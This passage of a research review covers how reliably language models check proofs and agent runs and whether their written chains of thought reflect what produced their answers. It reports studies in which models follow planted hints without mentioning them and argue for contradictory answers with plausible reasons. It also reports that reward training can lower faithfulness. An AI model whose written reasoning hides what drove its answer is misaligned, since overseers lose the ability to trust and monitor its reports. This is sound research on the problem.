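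General-purpose models also have trouble finding the first mistake in a long agent run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. At best, the models found it in 26.8% of runs on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use, although human annotators agreed fairly well on where the mistakes were. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on the annotations. Using it to choose among several runs by the same agent raised the success rate on one computer-use benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%.

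### Grading whole proofs

Rameshkumar and colleagues found that models became worse at checking proofs as the proofs grew longer, but flaws in the original proofs may have contributed. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 48 experts grade its proofs. Five models wrote the proofs for 272 university-level problems, and seven models then graded them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

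The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, so 32.3% were flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the flawed ones, which is about 12% of all the proofs. Since it passed 74.1% in total, about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. The last column of the table gives this calculation for three of the judges:

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Flawed share of the passes |
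|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because it rejected 12.3% of the good proofs, which partly offset the many flawed ones it passed.

When a model grades proofs, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness on harder problems, where fewer of the proofs are likely to be correct. GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the correct proofs. If it kept the same error rates on a set where only 20% of the proofs were correct, about 62% of the proofs it passed would be flawed.

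Many flawed proofs were nearly right. In analysis, for example, a typical mistake was to confuse uniform and pointwise convergence. In one graph theory proof, the model ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. Some judges gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Stricter instructions hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's grades, and their correlation with the experts' grades fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better judges will require further training rather than better prompts. Newer models may already grade more accurately.

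### Does the text reflect what produced the answer?

Even a correct proof may not have influenced the answer. Researchers often test for this by asking a question with and without a hint at a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced the model, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right choice was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

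Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. When they used a hint, the rate at which they revealed it was often below 20% and sometimes as low as 1%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) recounts this result and describes a study by Young (2026) of 12 open models. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and how a model was trained predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

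Part of the variation comes from the tests themselves. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that the result depends on which classifier decides whether a chain acknowledges the hint. It also matters whether a test checks the model's reasoning or its final answer, since the two can differ in what they acknowledge, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

Planted hints are artificial, but in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model had apparently settled on "yes" for a reason it did not write down.

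Another approach is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut chains short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text. If corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not depend on that step. In a similar experiment described in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, steps stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. This fits the earlier finding that once reasoning models reach a first answer, they mostly repeat and justify it.

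*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, instead changes the part of the question that the chain presented as decisive, then checks whether the model's behavior changes as the chain implies. In Fae's case, this could mean deleting the rule that every cat is a mammal. A model that relied on this rule should no longer be able to prove that Fae is warm-blooded, while one that answered from its knowledge of cats would probably still write "true".

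Hint tests may make reasoning about long proofs look less faithful than it is. A model can follow a simple hint within a forward pass without writing about it, but it cannot complete a search that way if the search is too deep for the forward pass. When a model reliably solves path-star puzzles much deeper than it can solve without written reasoning, the writing must help produce the answer. Some sentences may still contribute nothing, and the text may omit things that influenced the answer.

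### Does rewarding right answers improve the steps?

Much of the training behind reasoning models rewards the final answer and ignores the steps. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the steps. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on grade-school math problems and had GPT-4o check its solutions for errors before and after training. They call a solution coherent if GPT-4o finds no error in it.

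On problems that the model solved both before and after training, the share of coherent solutions rose to as much as 96%. On problems that only the trained model solved, the share rose from 0% to about 85%, but this comparison is uninformative because the team counted every solution with a wrong answer as incoherent, which guaranteed the 0%.

Samineni and colleagues warn that a solution can have no visible local errors and still be invalid as a whole. The warning is sound, but their experiment provides little evidence for it, since it measured coherence only where the answer was right and did not measure validity. GPT-4o also classified only 57.8% of human-labelled solutions correctly. An example in its instructions shows why checking calculations is not enough. In a survey of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. A solution adds 80 and 60 and concludes that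 140 students like at least one of the two. The arithmetic is correct, but the solution double-counts the 40 students who like both, and the answer should be 100.

Stronger evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. Samineni and colleagues cite experiments by Stechly and colleagues in which models learned from written solution traces. The validity of a trace did not correlate with whether the final answer was right. Those models learned by imitation, though, not from rewards.

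The effect of such training on faithfulness is also disputed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only verifiable answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. According to *Lie to Me*, an earlier comparison found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. Both results can be right, because that comparison used only hints about the user's opinion and the models differed in more than their training.

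### What a reader can infer

If a program has formally checked a whole chain, the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the model searched carefully, guessed well or decided on its answer before writing the proof. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statements, so someone still has to check that they mean what the original question meant and that the premises are true. Models can translate even difficult material correctly. In *Law And Order* (2026), models translated tax law into formal rules and repaired the translation over several rounds. GPT-6 then got every line right on a separately written test set. Earlier errors had been concentrated in the longer calculations.

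A chain that is merely plausible gives much weaker support. Its answer may well be right, especially if the model is usually right on similar questions, but then the reason to trust it is the model's record rather than the argument. The reader should trace the conclusion back to the premises and check the steps it depends on, especially any rule not in the premises. Errors elsewhere in the text do not affect the proof. If the chain stops before the conclusion, valid steps alone are not evidence that the model was close to reaching it.

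"Cannot be proved" is harder to check because it is a claim about every possible proof. The A\* search that Opedal and colleagues used reports that a goal is unprovable only when its queue is empty, meaning that no facts remain to be explored. A model that gives up after trying a few branches has not shown that the goal is unprovable. Similarly, *VeriLogic* (2026), a training method that rewards models for proofs that a program can verify, does not treat "unknown" as verified when the model fails to prove either a claim or its opposite.

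For simple rules like those in Fae's problem, a model could support the claim that no proof exists by listing everything that follows from the premises. Here, the list is that Fae is a cat, a mammal, a carnivore, warm-blooded and a meat-eater. To confirm that the premises don't prove Fae is a fish, a reader can check that no rule adds anything to the list and that "fish" is not on it. Naming one missing fact is enough only if every possible proof needs that fact. In richer logics, the list of consequences may never end, and even a long failed search may not show whether a proof exists.
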